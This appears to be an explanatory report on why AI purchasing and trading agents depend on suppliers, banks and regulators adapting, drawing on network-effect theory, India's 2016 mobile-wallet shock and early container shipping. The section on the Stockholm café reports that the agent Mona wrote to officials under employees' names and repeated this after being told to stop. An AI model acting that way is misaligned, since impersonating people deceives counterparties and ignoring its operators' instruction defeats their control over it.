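# How dependence on counterparties adapting limits the deployment pace of autonomous AI agents

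## What an AI agent needs from the firms it deals with

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software and answer customers, and increasingly to buy, sell, book and negotiate. Buying, selling, booking and negotiating require a counterparty, which is the supplier, customer, bank, platform or public office on the other side of the transaction. If the counterparty refuses to deal with an agent or cannot check what the agent tells it, a more capable agent may get no further than a weaker one. Some of the delay in deploying agents could therefore come from firms that never decided to use them.

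As of late 2026, agents do a fair amount of ordinary commerce. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, that Meta said shopping was the most common use of its consumer agent Muse, with purchases averaging over $200. An agent has run a café in Stockholm since April.

### Buying a part from a new supplier

Suppose a manufacturer of industrial pumps needs 2,000 pressure sensors. Its usual supplier has run short, so its AI purchasing agent has to buy from a firm it has never dealt with.

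The agent can find that firm alone, using search engines, trade directories and data sheets, though it misses some information. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) points out that people also hear of suppliers from colleagues and at conferences, and that sellers scatter the facts about a product over sales pages, manuals and testimonials. A supplier could speed up the search by publishing its parts, prices and stock in one machine-readable file, but the agent can search without it.

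An agent can often get a price by email. The shipping company Maersk deployed agents from the start-up Pactum in 2021 to negotiate freight contracts, and according to the technology publisher O'Reilly, they handle everything from first contact through several rounds of bargaining. The carriers were already Maersk's suppliers, so they had a reason to answer. Firms have less reason to answer a buyer they don't know, and Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by an agent in charge of a San Francisco shop, mentions vendors who stop replying. A sales office that gets a hundred quote requests a day from agents, most of which don't produce a sale, will want a filter or software that quotes automatically. Other suppliers quote only to account holders, and there the agent may face a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) or need a code sent to somebody's phone. Montes Sanabria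 and Alvarez Vecino note that even services that offer programs a direct connection tend to make a person register first through a web form.

The supplier then wants to know whom it is dealing with. The agent can write from the pump maker's email domain and give its company number, but a fraudster's agent can imitate much of this. Birch describes the merchant's problem as knowing who placed the next order. To solve it, the supplier has to set up a way to check a credential that ties the agent to the company and states what the agent may spend. If the supplier sells on credit, its bank and its credit insurer (which pays out when a buyer defaults) would also have to decide whether to treat an order that no employee placed as valid.

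The agent can read the supplier's standard terms, compare them with the pump maker's own and propose changes, probably faster than a lawyer would. The law determines whether the agent's acceptance binds the pump maker, but the supplier also has to be willing to rely on that acceptance, and may want a clause confirming that it can. *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical purchase, in which software moves an order for electronic components to a second supplier during a shortage. The parts arrive on time but under a different warranty and dispute procedures, which starts to matter weeks later when defect rates rise. The buyer could have prevented this problem on its own by instructing the software to insist on an equivalent warranty.

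How easily an agent can pay depends on where the payment happens. If the agent approves the invoice inside the pump maker's accounts system, which then sends an ordinary bank transfer, neither bank has to change anything. If the agent pays by card on the supplier's website, the checks are designed for a cardholder with a phone in hand. The card issuer then has to decide how an agent may pass them and who bears the loss when a purchase is unauthorised. Payment companies have therefore begun writing protocols for agents, which are shared rules for the messages that two parties' systems exchange.

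People still unload the sensors and test a sample. The agent can book the carrier and follow the shipment if it can read the carrier's updates. Crossing borders adds parties. Zhang describes a single order involving a purchasing system in the United States, a supplier under EU law, a logistics provider in Asia and settlement in another jurisdiction. If customs holds the crate, a broker needs instructions from the importer and has to know whether it may accept them from an AI agent.

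Finally, suppose one sensor in twenty fails. The agent can collect the test results and file a claim, but it can't settle a dispute about its own authority. In another of Zhang's cases, software buys during a price spike and the invoice is 12 percent above the expected range. The supplier says the order was valid, and the buyer says the software had no authority to buy at that price. To resolve the dispute, both firms need a record they trust of what the agent was allowed to do and what it did, and their insurers would want the same record before paying anything. Zhang expects small suppliers to fare worst, because they lack compliance departments and have little power to renegotiate.

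### Interfaces, contracts and verification

Counterparty adaptation means the changes a counterparty makes to its interfaces, contracts or checks to deal with agents. In the sensor purchase, the interface changes were the machine-readable catalogue, the automated quotes and a sign-up process a program can complete. The contract changes were the clause on the agent's acceptance, the rules on who bears a loss and the insurance wording. The changes to checks were the credential at the start and the shared record at the end.

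How much a supplier has to do depends on how the agent reaches it. The supplier can build an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The agent can instead use the web page, inbox or phone line the supplier already keeps for people, which costs the supplier nothing in advance. A third option is an adapter, a device, program or intermediary that lets a new system work with partners who have not changed. For example, a parts distributor could take agents' orders through an API and email them to small manufacturers.

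An agent that uses web pages made for people avoids the interface problem but still faces the other two. For example, the start-up Andon Labs, which tests agents by giving them real money, put an agent nicknamed Mona in charge of the Stockholm café. Brooks (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, that Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona faced little verification. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the police website for the seating permit did not require BankID, the Swedish electronic identity. A site that did require it would presumably have needed a person. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing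 department under an employee's name, reasoning that officials answer a human name faster, and did so again under a different employee's name after being told to stop.

Andon Labs stood in for the agent on contracts. The company signed the lease and formally employed the baristas, so the landlord and the staff had an ordinary legal person to hold to account. Impersonation is a much worse substitute because it works only until somebody checks, and every discovered case gives the counterparty a reason to start checking.

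### Hadfield and Koh's economy of agents, and Bryan's reply

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a handbook chapter, is the fullest economic treatment of widespread trading by AI agents. It considers agents that can take an instruction as general as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform and enter into whatever transactions the plan needs. Agents that shop for people would make it easier to search for products and compare prices. But they would match their owners' wishes imperfectly, and if many of them erred in the same direction, prices would stop reflecting what people want. Owners could give agents that negotiate for them whatever preferences they chose, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade. The value of one firm's agent may also depend on which agents other firms have bought, which can produce a network effect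 (a technology being worth more to each user the more others use it).

AI agents might remove the coordination problems that have limited how large companies can grow. If so, some firms could depend less on counterparties by taking over their work. For example, a pump maker whose agents coordinate production cheaply might make its own sensors instead of waiting for a supplier.

Companies register with a state so that they can sue and be sued, and Hadfield and Koh argue that both sides need this before they will enter into a contract. AI agents have no equivalent registration. One remedy would register each agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control, and ordinary agency rules make a principal answer only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Another remedy would make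 the agent a legal person, like a corporation, but it would then need its own assets for a court to seize. Hadfield and Koh are also unsure how long an agent's record should last. Future partners can punish bad conduct only if they can see it, but a permanent record might shut an agent out of trade over one accident, and without robust record-keeping an agent might erase or falsify its record.

Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, was the chapter's discussant. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, does not doubt the technology, and cites a benchmark on which the length of task that leading models could handle had doubled every seven months, to two hours by mid-2025. (At that rate it passes ten hours before the end of 2026.) Bryan's subject is why agents will nonetheless affect the economy much less than they could. The reply ranks five challenges from easiest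 to hardest:

1. People must be able to explain to the agent what they want done.
2. They must ensure that the agent actually tries to do it.
3. The agent must still be able to do it once it interacts with other people and other agents, who respond to what it does.
4. The agent must get the information or help it needs from other humans or AIs.
5. Partners, vendors, customers and regulators must permit the agent to act.

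Bryan regards the first two as technical and, for the sake of argument, assumes they are solved. The last three are harder because they depend on what managers want, what other AIs do and what regulators demand, so a better algorithm does not settle them. Bryan borrows the word "architecture" from management research for the relatively fixed features of a firm and its surroundings, such as reputation, managers' skills, informal understandings with suppliers, laws and licensing rules. A worker can try a chatbot without disturbing any of these, but an agent that negotiates purchases disturbs several at once. Bryan therefore expects the agent's benefits to lag its technical capability, "perhaps by many years".

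Bryan's example is a car maker sourcing an input. Inside the company, workers may hide how much the new input helps them, and people whose careers depend on the decision will try to influence the agent. In dealings with the supplier, agents might negotiate a 20,000-page contract covering more contingencies than any person could understand. Somebody has to sign that contract, which raises the question of whether the signer should be liable for it. The supplier also needs a way to know that the agent represents the car maker. Even a contract that long can't cover every situation. Where it doesn't, long-standing business partners rely on goodwill, and Bryan asks what would make an agent behave well in those cases.

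The historical comparison starts with a farmer in 1885, three years after Edison's Pearl Street power station opened and shortly before Daimler and Benz announced their vehicles. The farmer could foresee an electric lamp in the kitchen and a quicker drive to market. The larger gains came from tractors and electric water pumps, and the farmer would still have lacked many of these gains thirty years later. Tractors needed matching plows, adjustable-width treads for cotton and corn, local dealers, larger farms, grain silos, railway spurs and mechanics for hire. Electricity needed organisations to finance and build rural grids, new farm tools and national standards. Following the economic historian Paul David, Bryan notes that electricity had small effects in factories while it only replaced the old power source at slightly lower cost. The effects became large once it allowed new layouts and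 the assembly line.

These are analogies, and Bryan doesn't use them to measure anything. They also mix several causes of delay. The dealer, the railway and the grid company are the farmer's counterparties, but the treads were a matter of product development, and the layout of a factory was up to its owner. The comparison with electricity fails in one important respect, because an electric pump is useless until a line reaches the farm, whereas an agent can send an email today to a supplier that has done nothing to prepare for it.

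### The claim under test

The claim is that firms deploy agents in their dealings with other firms later, or more narrowly, than the agents' abilities would allow, because the other firms must first change their interfaces, contracts or checks. If it is right, a pump maker whose suppliers have adapted will hand more of its purchasing to an agent than an identical pump maker with the same agent and internal rules whose suppliers have not. The claim covers Bryan's fifth challenge and the parts of the third and fourth that lie outside the firm.

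A good share of the delay seems to come from slow change inside the adopting firm rather than among its counterparties. SupplyChain360's *AI Adoption Outpaces Procurement Readiness* reports a survey in which 91% of companies had a senior-level mandate to implement AI, but progress stalled over data privacy (64%), cost (56%), governance (55%) and a lack of technical fluency (52%). A supplier could do little about any of these. Much of Zhang's advice is also for the buyer, who should write down spending limits, approved suppliers and the cases that an agent must pass to a person.

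The investment firm Activant Capital argues that companies already have most of what they need in their audit trails and spending controls, and that the distrust holding consumers back barely slows businesses. Activant has invested in two companies that build identity and payment tools for agents, though its argument somewhat plays down the need for such tools. Activant is right about the buyer's side of the problem, but a new supplier gets no assurance from the buyer's internal controls unless it can see and check them.

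If agents accomplished as much through inboxes and web pages as through interfaces built for them, that would be evidence against the claim that counterparties limit the pace of deployment. So would finding that agents spread just as slowly in work that never leaves the firm, or that few agents use the access suppliers give them. If adapters turn out to be cheap to build, the claim could still hold, but only for a short time.

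The Stockholm café run by the AI agent Mona is evidence against a strong version of the claim that agents can be deployed only as fast as their counterparties adapt. Mona had suppliers, permits and staff within weeks, and caused most of the later problems itself. PYMNTS counted five missed deadlines with the main wholesaler and ten separate orders to one disposables supplier in 48 hours. Andon Labs told Brooks that the ordering errors were probably due to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The café also had problems that no change by the wholesalers would fix. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café logged fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the takings.

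But mistakes in ordering bread and napkins do little harm, and a real company stood behind every order. A mistake matters more when the order is for a sensor on which a pump's safety depends. Some of Mona's mistakes also burdened the wholesalers, because it often sent them several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. Willison objects that these people had never agreed to be part of an experiment. Suppliers may put up with this from one café. If thousands of buyers' agents did the same, many suppliers would probably start filtering their inboxes, and the route that needs no adaptation would become less usable as agents spread.

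## Theory: adoption when the benefit depends on what others do

A supplier benefits from adapting to agents only if enough customers use them. A customer's agent saves less work if few suppliers can deal with it, so each side may wait for the other. Long before AI agents existed, economists worked out the conditions under which this waiting ends, mostly by studying telephones, computers and payment systems.

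### Critical mass

Let x be the share of a firm's trading partners that can deal with agents. A firm that gets ready for agents itself gains

a + b·x − c

a year. The stand-alone gain a is what readiness brings even if no partner is ready. For example, a tidy catalogue also helps the supplier's own sales staff. The term b is the further gain if every partner is ready, and c is the yearly cost of software, checks, insurance and legal work. Setting the expression to zero and solving for x gives

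x* = (c − a)/b.

This is the critical mass, the share of adopters above which further adoption pays for itself and below which it dies out.

Suppose that a = 0, b = 100 and c = 30, in thousands of dollars a year, so that x* = 0.3, and that all firms are alike and consider only how many partners are ready today. If 20% are ready, a ready firm loses $10,000 a year. Some firms give up, which lowers the gain for the rest, until none is left. If 40% are ready, a ready firm gains $10,000 a year, and others join until all are ready and each gains $70,000. The market therefore has two stable outcomes: no firm is ready, or every firm is. All firms prefer the second, but a firm that becomes ready alone loses $30,000 a year.

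Now suppose that $20,000 of the cost was programming, and AI starts writing the integration code for almost nothing. Then c falls to 10 and the critical mass falls to 10%. In a market where 20% of firms are ready, that share was shrinking before, but now it grows until every firm has joined, even though the agents are no better. If no firms are ready, adoption still doesn't start, because the first firm to move would lose $10,000. Better agents also lower the critical mass, by raising b. With b = 200 and the old cost of 30, it is 15%.

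The threshold disappears only when the stand-alone gain covers the cost. Once c has fallen to 10, a catalogue that saves the supplier's own staff $10,000 a year removes the threshold, whereas doubling b only lowers it from 10% to 5%.

Real markets are more complicated than this model. Much of the cost of readiness is upfront, and a firm that has paid it won't remove the system, so adoption below the critical mass may stall rather than reverse. Firms also differ in how much they gain from adopting alone, and a few with large gains may adopt first and raise adoption enough for others to follow. Finally, x is the share among a firm's own partners, so the pump industry could pass its critical mass while the furniture industry stays at zero.

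### Trades that need several parties

A trade can run from machine to machine only if both the buyer and the seller are ready. If 30% of buyers and 30% of sellers are ready, and they meet at random, both are ready in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of trades. Many tasks need more than two parties. The sensor order, for example, involved a supplier, a card issuer, a credit insurer, a carrier and a customs broker. If each of these five is ready with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the agent can complete the order unaided about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

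| Share of firms ready | Trades with both sides ready | Tasks with all five partners ready |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% |

On these assumptions, unaided work by agents stays rare for most of the transition, then grows quickly near the end. At 50% readiness, someone who looked only at the last column might conclude that agents had failed.

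These assumptions are rather pessimistic, though. Ready buyers will look for ready sellers, and in the best case the ready 30% on each side all trade with one another. Large firms also tend to move earlier and trade more. If the ready 30% on each side account for 70% of orders, then 49% of orders can run between machines. Partners that use the same software will often become ready together, which makes it more likely that all five partners in a five-partner task are ready.

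How much an unready partner matters also depends on what the firm wants from the agent. With five partners, each 80% likely to be ready, a person has to step in for one of them on average, and the agent still does the other four-fifths of the work. This is a small loss for a firm that mainly wants to save labour, but a large one for a firm that needs an answer within minutes, because the whole order waits for that person.

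### Expectations and compatibility

In the simple model, firms react to the share of partners that are ready today, but usually they have to guess what others will do next. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, model consumers who make such guesses. A consumer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is its worth to that person with no other users and v(y) is the extra worth of a network expected to have y users. Each additional expected user raises v by less than the one before. Consumers form their expectations first, then firms choose how much to sell, and Katz and Shapiro keep only the outcomes in which those expectations are correct.

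Even with this restriction, the same costs and tastes can lead to several outcomes. If consumers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. An expectation that several firms will share the market can also come true. When all the products work together, a buyer of any brand joins the same network, so there is only one outcome. The firms sell equal amounts, and total sales are higher than in any outcome without full compatibility.

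Katz and Shapiro distinguish two ways of making products compatible. Firms can agree on a standard, which any firm whose product it covers can veto. Or a single firm can build an adapter that makes its own product work with another firm's. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM machines.

Firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility because it helps smaller rivals win their customers, and they may oppose it even when buyers and sellers together would gain. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. Firms as a group also have too little reason to pay for full compatibility, since part of the benefit goes to their customers.

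An online marketplace that already has most of the sellers may therefore see little reason to let outside agents in, while a small shop may welcome them. An adapter lets agents use the marketplace anyway, unless the marketplace can block it. Katz and Shapiro expected fights over adapters, and noted that video game console makers were already in court over ones that ran competitors' games.

### Bandwagons, inertia and momentum

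Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry does not get stuck with an old technology if all its firms prefer a new one and know this about each other. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain why in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field. Suppose firms choose one after another, and each would switch if all the others did. If the rest have switched by the last firm's turn, it will switch too. The firm before it can foresee this, so it will also switch if all the earlier firms have. The same reasoning applies back to the first firm, which switches and starts a bandwagon.

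The argument is fairly convincing for two firms. With a thousand firms, each has to see what every earlier firm did and trust the reasoning of every later one. Farrell and Klemperer consider such reasoning unreliable when the chain is long.

It also breaks down when firms don't know what the others want. Suppose a manufacturer and its main supplier would each gain 40 if both switched to ordering through agents, but a firm that switches alone loses 30. If the manufacturer thinks the supplier will follow with probability p, the expected value of switching first is 40p − 30(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. If each firm thinks the other has a 40% chance of following, both wait, although each would have followed the other. The chance that the other firm might go first makes waiting even more attractive. This is excess inertia, where a group stays with an old technology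 although all would gain if all switched. According to Farrell and Klemperer, the 1985 analysis found that talking need not help when firms are unsure of each other's preferences.

Inertia can also come from an installed base, the people who already use the old technology. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, considered switches that have to happen gradually. The first to move have few others to trade with for a while, and those who move later mostly avoid this, so everyone may prefer to move late. A temporary price cut by the old technology's seller can then keep the new technology out permanently.

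The installed base is probably a weaker obstacle for agents than it was for many earlier technologies, because a supplier that opens an API can keep its phone line and its existing customers. A typist who learns a new keyboard, by contrast, loses some skill on the old one. Farrell and Klemperer note that using two networks at once reduces what early movers lose. The main obstacle for agents is the cost of running a second sales channel for what may be very few customers.

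The opposite problem is excess momentum, in which a switch goes ahead even though those left behind lose more than those who move gain. Suppose large manufacturers would save $5 million by taking suppliers' calls and invoices only through agents, while small suppliers who still use the phone would lose $8 million. The manufacturers will switch because they don't bear the suppliers' loss. If there are only two groups, and the one that has yet to choose can coordinate internally, the only possible mistake is excess momentum, because that group considers its own loss from splitting the network but ignores the other group's. So counterparties that adapt slowly don't always hold agents back, and some may be cut off instead.

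### A 2026 model of trade between AI agents

The older models treat users as people or firms choosing a product. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, model AI agents and humans that trade with one another and can also produce for themselves. Take two of them, A and B. In every period A spends a share p of its money with B, and B spends a share q of its money with A. What A spends on its own production stays with A. Over time A ends up holding q/(p + q) of all the money. If a dollar brings A a utility of h at home and m when spent with B, A's utility per period is

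q[pm + (1 − p)h]/(p + q).

Raising p increases this only if q is greater than h/(m − h). If B's products are three times as good as A's own, A gains by buying from B only if B spends more than half of its money with A. The threshold exists because a dollar A spends at home remains available for the next period, while a dollar spent with B may not come back. Since q can't exceed 1, A can gain by buying only if B's products are more than twice as good as its own.

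Zero trade is always an equilibrium. If B never buys from A, A never gets back any money it spends with B, however good B's products are. With more than two agents, Cai and colleagues find equilibria in which much more powerful agents contribute nothing to weaker ones, because the weaker ones don't buy from them.

The threshold h/(m − h) is similar to x*, since trade starts only if the other side participates enough. But the requirement that quality double depends on the strong assumptions that the amount of money is fixed, nobody changes prices, and home production uses up no money. A real factory pays for wages and materials, and a powerful seller with no buyers would normally cut its price. The model is useful mainly as a reminder that one-sided trade may not last, and it is weak evidence that very capable AI would go unused.

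### Ways out of a standstill

#### Subsidies and guarantees

Suppose that the market has 1,000 firms, a = 0, b = 100, c = 30 and nobody is ready. A sponsor could pay each firm the loss it faces on the day it joins. The first firm needs $30,000, a firm joining at 10% needs $20,000, and from 30% onwards firms join unpaid. The sponsor pays 300 firms an average of $15,000, or $4.5 million in all. If AI cuts c to 10, it pays 100 firms an average of $5,000, or $0.5 million. Cutting the cost to a third thus makes the push nine times cheaper. (A slow transition costs more in both cases, since the early firms keep losing money until the market reaches its critical mass.)

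A small subsidy may achieve nothing. If giving every firm $5,000 lowers the critical mass from 30% to 25%, adoption still shrinks in a market where only 10% of firms are ready. A guarantee might be cheaper. If the sponsor credibly promises to cover joiners' losses whenever fewer than 30% of firms join, all firms can join safely and the sponsor never has to pay. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) observes that such conditional contracts are possible in theory but seem uncommon in practice.

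#### Large first users and mandates

If a customer that accounts for 35% of a supplier's sales starts ordering through agents, the supplier's x rises from zero to 0.35, past the threshold of 0.3. Farrell and Klemperer argue that size gives a firm the ability to lead, and that a market is less likely to get stuck if at least one layer consists of a few large firms. A large buyer can also mandate that its partners adopt the technology. A mandate works even on suppliers for whom adoption doesn't pay, provided that losing the customer would be worse.

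#### Standards

A common standard lets firms prepare for one kind of agent instead of several. But Farrell and Klemperer say standard-setting is slow when the participants want different standards, because each side holds out, hoping the other will give in. In the meantime, the market can splinter into networks that are all too small. Their survey gives the example of fax, which was invented in 1843 but held back by incompatible systems until the industry agreed on a standard in the late 1970s. Two equally good kinds of 56K modem likewise slowed each other's spread until an international body issued a third standard that everyone could adopt.

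#### Adapters

Using an adapter doesn't require anyone else's agreement. An agent that can use web pages and email made for people carries a sort of adapter with it. This changes the model, because the agent can deal with some counterparties that haven't adapted to it.

Suppose a trade with an unready supplier brings 30% of the full benefit. A buyer with b = 100 and c = 30 then gains 30 + 70x − 30 = 70x, which is never negative, so buyers no longer need a critical mass and can adopt agents without waiting for suppliers. The supplier, however, has less reason to get ready. It already receives 30% of the benefit from agents' orders without doing anything, so getting ready adds only 70x − 30, and its threshold rises from 30% of customers to 43%. But since buyers don't have to wait, the share using agents can pass 43%, and suppliers then get ready too.

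If the web page gives 80% of the benefit, getting ready adds at most 20 to the supplier's income and costs 30, so the supplier never adapts. Agents spread anyway, but deliver only 80% of their potential benefit. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how well agents can use interfaces made for people, and on whether suppliers keep letting them. If a supplier blocks agents' orders, the buyers' benefit from that supplier falls back to zero.

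#### A common date

When no one wants to switch first, everyone can agree to switch at the same time. In early 1886 most railways in the American South ran on rails five feet apart, while the usual distance in the North was 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two met, workers had to reload freight or lift the cars onto different wheels. The southern companies met in Atlanta that February and agreed to change over on 31 May and 1 June. Crews spent weeks beforehand driving spikes where the moved rail would go. Over the two days they shifted one rail three inches inward on more than 11,000 miles of track, which brought the spacing close enough to the northern one for cars to run on both networks.

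Such agreements are fragile if firms can't control exactly when they switch. Farrell and Klemperer describe Ostrovsky and Schwarz's model of this problem. Suppose two firms agree on a date, but each may miss it slightly. A day alone on the new system costs a firm 60, and a day alone on the old one costs it 40. Each firm would then accept at most a 40% chance of going first. The two chances add up to 100%, so at least one firm always wants to delay a little, and the agreement breaks down even though both would gain from the switch.

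The railways could coordinate their switch more easily because there were few enough companies to meet in one city, everyone could see whether the crews had done the work, and a line that kept the old gauge would have cut itself off from its neighbours. A pump maker has hundreds of suppliers, which also sell to other industries. But they have less need to switch on a common date, because a supplier can take orders from both people and agents on the same day, while an ordinary track has only one gauge at a time.

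### Estimates of the effect

#### Indian mobile wallets

To measure how much adoption depends on other people's adoption, researchers need a temporary shock that makes many firms adopt at once. India had such a shock on 8 November 2016, when the government cancelled the two highest-value banknotes overnight. They made up 86.4% of the value of cash in circulation, and banks couldn't hand out replacements fast enough. The shortage eased in January and was largely over by February. In the meantime, shops could take payments through a mobile wallet, which required only a phone and a bank account to join, and small merchants paid no fees.

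Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, used the largest wallet company's records to compare districts with more and less severe cash shortages. New notes went first to bank branches that store currency, called currency chests, so the shortage was worse in districts where banks with such branches held a smaller share of deposits. In districts one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage, the value of wallet payments rose by 55% more and the number of shops using the wallet by 20% more.

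The effect outlasted the cash shortage. More exposed districts kept their new users and continued to gain new shops faster than less exposed ones through the spring of 2017. Shops might have stayed because they had already gone to the trouble of joining, but this wouldn't explain why others kept joining after cash had come back. The increase in payments was also 19% smaller for every 50 kilometres between a district and the nearest city where the wallet was already common.

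Crouzet and colleagues tested whether the shops had adopted the wallet simply because they learned about it from each other. They found no stronger response in districts where a shared language or dense Facebook ties would make learning easier. They also surveyed about 430 Indian adults who had started using electronic payments in that period. 75% of them said that growing use on the other side of the market mattered to their decision, 56% named the lack of cash, and 44% had learned about electronic payments from friends or family. They recruited respondents online, so the sample may not represent Indian shopkeepers well.

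Crouzet and colleagues then fitted a model in which a shop's profit from the wallet rises linearly with the share of other shops using it. They estimate that the wallet brings 2.6% less profit than cash if no other shop uses it and 3.6% more if all do. The wallet and cash are therefore equally profitable when about 42% of the other shops have joined (2.6 divided by 6.2). But shops in the model also consider future profit, so some join earlier if they expect others to follow.

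In the model, without the dependence between shops, adoption some months after the shock would have been about 45% lower, and falling. This estimate assumes that shopkeepers felt the effects of the shortage for 90 days. If the effects lasted 240 days, the dependence accounts for roughly 25% of the response. If the government had replaced the notes in a month, the shorter shortage would have raised adoption by about one percentage point instead of 6.5. A shortage half as deep that lasted twice as long would have led to about 20% more adoption in the long run and spread it more evenly, because a brief shortage does little in places where hardly any shops have adopted yet.

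This is good evidence that dependence on others can be large even when the technology costs almost nothing to adopt. The 45% is harder to apply to agents. Preparing for agents costs a supplier more than printing a QR code, which raises the critical mass. But agents can deal with suppliers who aren't ready, while a wallet is useless in a shop that doesn't take it. The figure also describes how many shops had joined after a sudden shock, and it can't be used to estimate how many years firms will delay deploying agents.

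*Demographics and Technology Diffusion* (Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on Indian payments, found that businesses with younger customers have more reason to accept mobile payments, because younger people are more willing to use them. In its model, too few businesses adopt, and the remedy is to subsidise both the cost of joining and the cost of each transaction. Similarly, a supplier's incentive to adopt depends more on its own customers than on the average firm.

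#### American banks and software

An electronic transfer between two banks works only if both can handle it. Gowrisankaran and Stavins (2004) looked for this dependence in automated transfers between American banks and, as Farrell and Klemperer note, used differences between places to estimate it. All such work is difficult because neighbouring banks with similar customers may adopt together without influencing each other. The Indian study largely avoids this difficulty because the shortage came from outside.

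Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996) estimated that in the late 1980s the number of existing users accounted for up to 30% of the price of the leading spreadsheet program. Farrell and Klemperer point out that some of what this method counts as the value of the network of users may come from quality that the researchers didn't measure.

### The critics of lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued since the early 1990s that the theory predicts market failures that don't exist. Some of the supposed effects are only changes in price, in which buyers gain what sellers lose. Many others are real, but ownership or contracts can correct them. For example, a company that owns a whole network profits when the network grows, so it has a reason to subsidise the first users.

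Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, makes a similar case against government intervention. Small groups of users can bargain with each other, and firms can coordinate large groups. Network effects are confined to information technology, communications and some electronics, where firms also have good reasons to make their products work together, so nobody has to wait for one technology to win. Spulber adds that researchers have challenged some of the best-known cases of lock-in, and that new technology keeps arriving.

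Farrell and Klemperer reply that contracts and subsidies often can't fully solve the problem. Suppose a system costs 100 and is worth 60 to each of two groups, but works only if both join. It is worth building because its total value is 120. To give each group the right incentive, the builder should charge it the cost minus the benefit to the other group, or 100 − 60 = 40. The builder then collects 80 and loses 20. Charging each group 50 would work here because both value the system equally. If it were worth 90 to one group and 30 to the other, the second would refuse to pay 50, and the builder would have to know this to charge it less. Such bargaining gets hard when there are many participants with private information.

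In 2005 Klemperer, one of the theory's main contributors, judged that doubts about the importance of network effects in general were probably a minority view. In their survey, Farrell and Klemperer concede that case studies and statistics have not settled whether markets choose efficiently.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for how fast firms deploy agents. Liebowitz, Margolis and Spulber deny that markets often get stuck with the wrong technology, but not that adoption takes time, and a delay can be sensible. If AI will cut the cost of integration by two-thirds next year, a supplier may do well to wait, and its customers' agents will have to work without the integration until then.

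The critics are right that coordination matters. Firms that coordinate well will get ready as soon as a + b is greater than c. With b = 100 and c = 30, they will do so immediately, even if nobody else is ready yet. Firms that can't coordinate will wait until 30% of their partners are ready. A pump maker that buys most of its parts from five companies can probably coordinate with them in a few phone calls. One with 2,000 small suppliers probably can't, and would do better with agents that can use the suppliers' existing inboxes.

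## History: the shipping container

A shipping container is a metal box that cranes can move between trucks, trains and ships without anyone unpacking the goods inside. It saves little if nobody at the other end can lift it or carry it inland, so a shipping line that wanted to use containers needed ports, unions, railways, regulators and its own customers to change too. Economists have measured in some detail how fast containers spread, which makes this one of the better-documented cases of a technology that needed counterparties to adapt.

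### The first ten years

Before containers, dockworkers loaded ships largely by hand, a method called breakbulk. A typical ocean-going ship of the 1950s carried about 200,000 separate crates, bags, barrels and bales. Moving goods across an ocean often cost 15 or even 20 percent of their value, according to *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time* (Levinson, 2017). Much of this cost arose in port. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) cites a 1964 breakdown for a truckload of medicine sent from Chicago to Nancy, France, in which the ports made up 49% of the cost and the ocean voyage 24%.

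Malcom McLean, who owned a large trucking company in North Carolina, wanted to send truck trailers along the coast by ship to avoid traffic jams. Without their wheels, the trailer bodies could be stacked. Federal rules barred trucking companies from owning ships, so McLean sold his trucking company in 1955 and bought a ship line, later called Sea-Land. On 26 April 1956 a crane in Newark lifted 58 containers onto a converted tanker, the Ideal-X, and five days later trucks met it in Houston.

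Ports such as New York and London were reluctant to spend much on an unproven technology, so many ship lines worked from small ports and installed their own cranes. The Matson line began carrying containers between California and Hawaii in 1958, and an Australian ship began a service between Melbourne and Fremantle in 1964. Until 1966, containers were used almost entirely for domestic trade in the United States and Australia. On such routes, a single company could supply the containers and ships and arrange the handling at both ends, so it needed few others to adapt.

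### Incompatible boxes and the international standard

Each company chose the box that suited its own business. Sea-Land began with 33-foot containers because they fitted the decks of its tankers, then moved to 35 feet, the longest trailer that Pennsylvania allowed on its roads. Matson chose 24 feet for Hawaii's narrow roads. The Australian ship's containers were 16 feet 8 inches long. According to the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the standard* (2018), some boxes could be stacked, but others would be crushed under the weight. Some had slots for forklifts, some had eyes for hooks, and others had special fittings at the corners.

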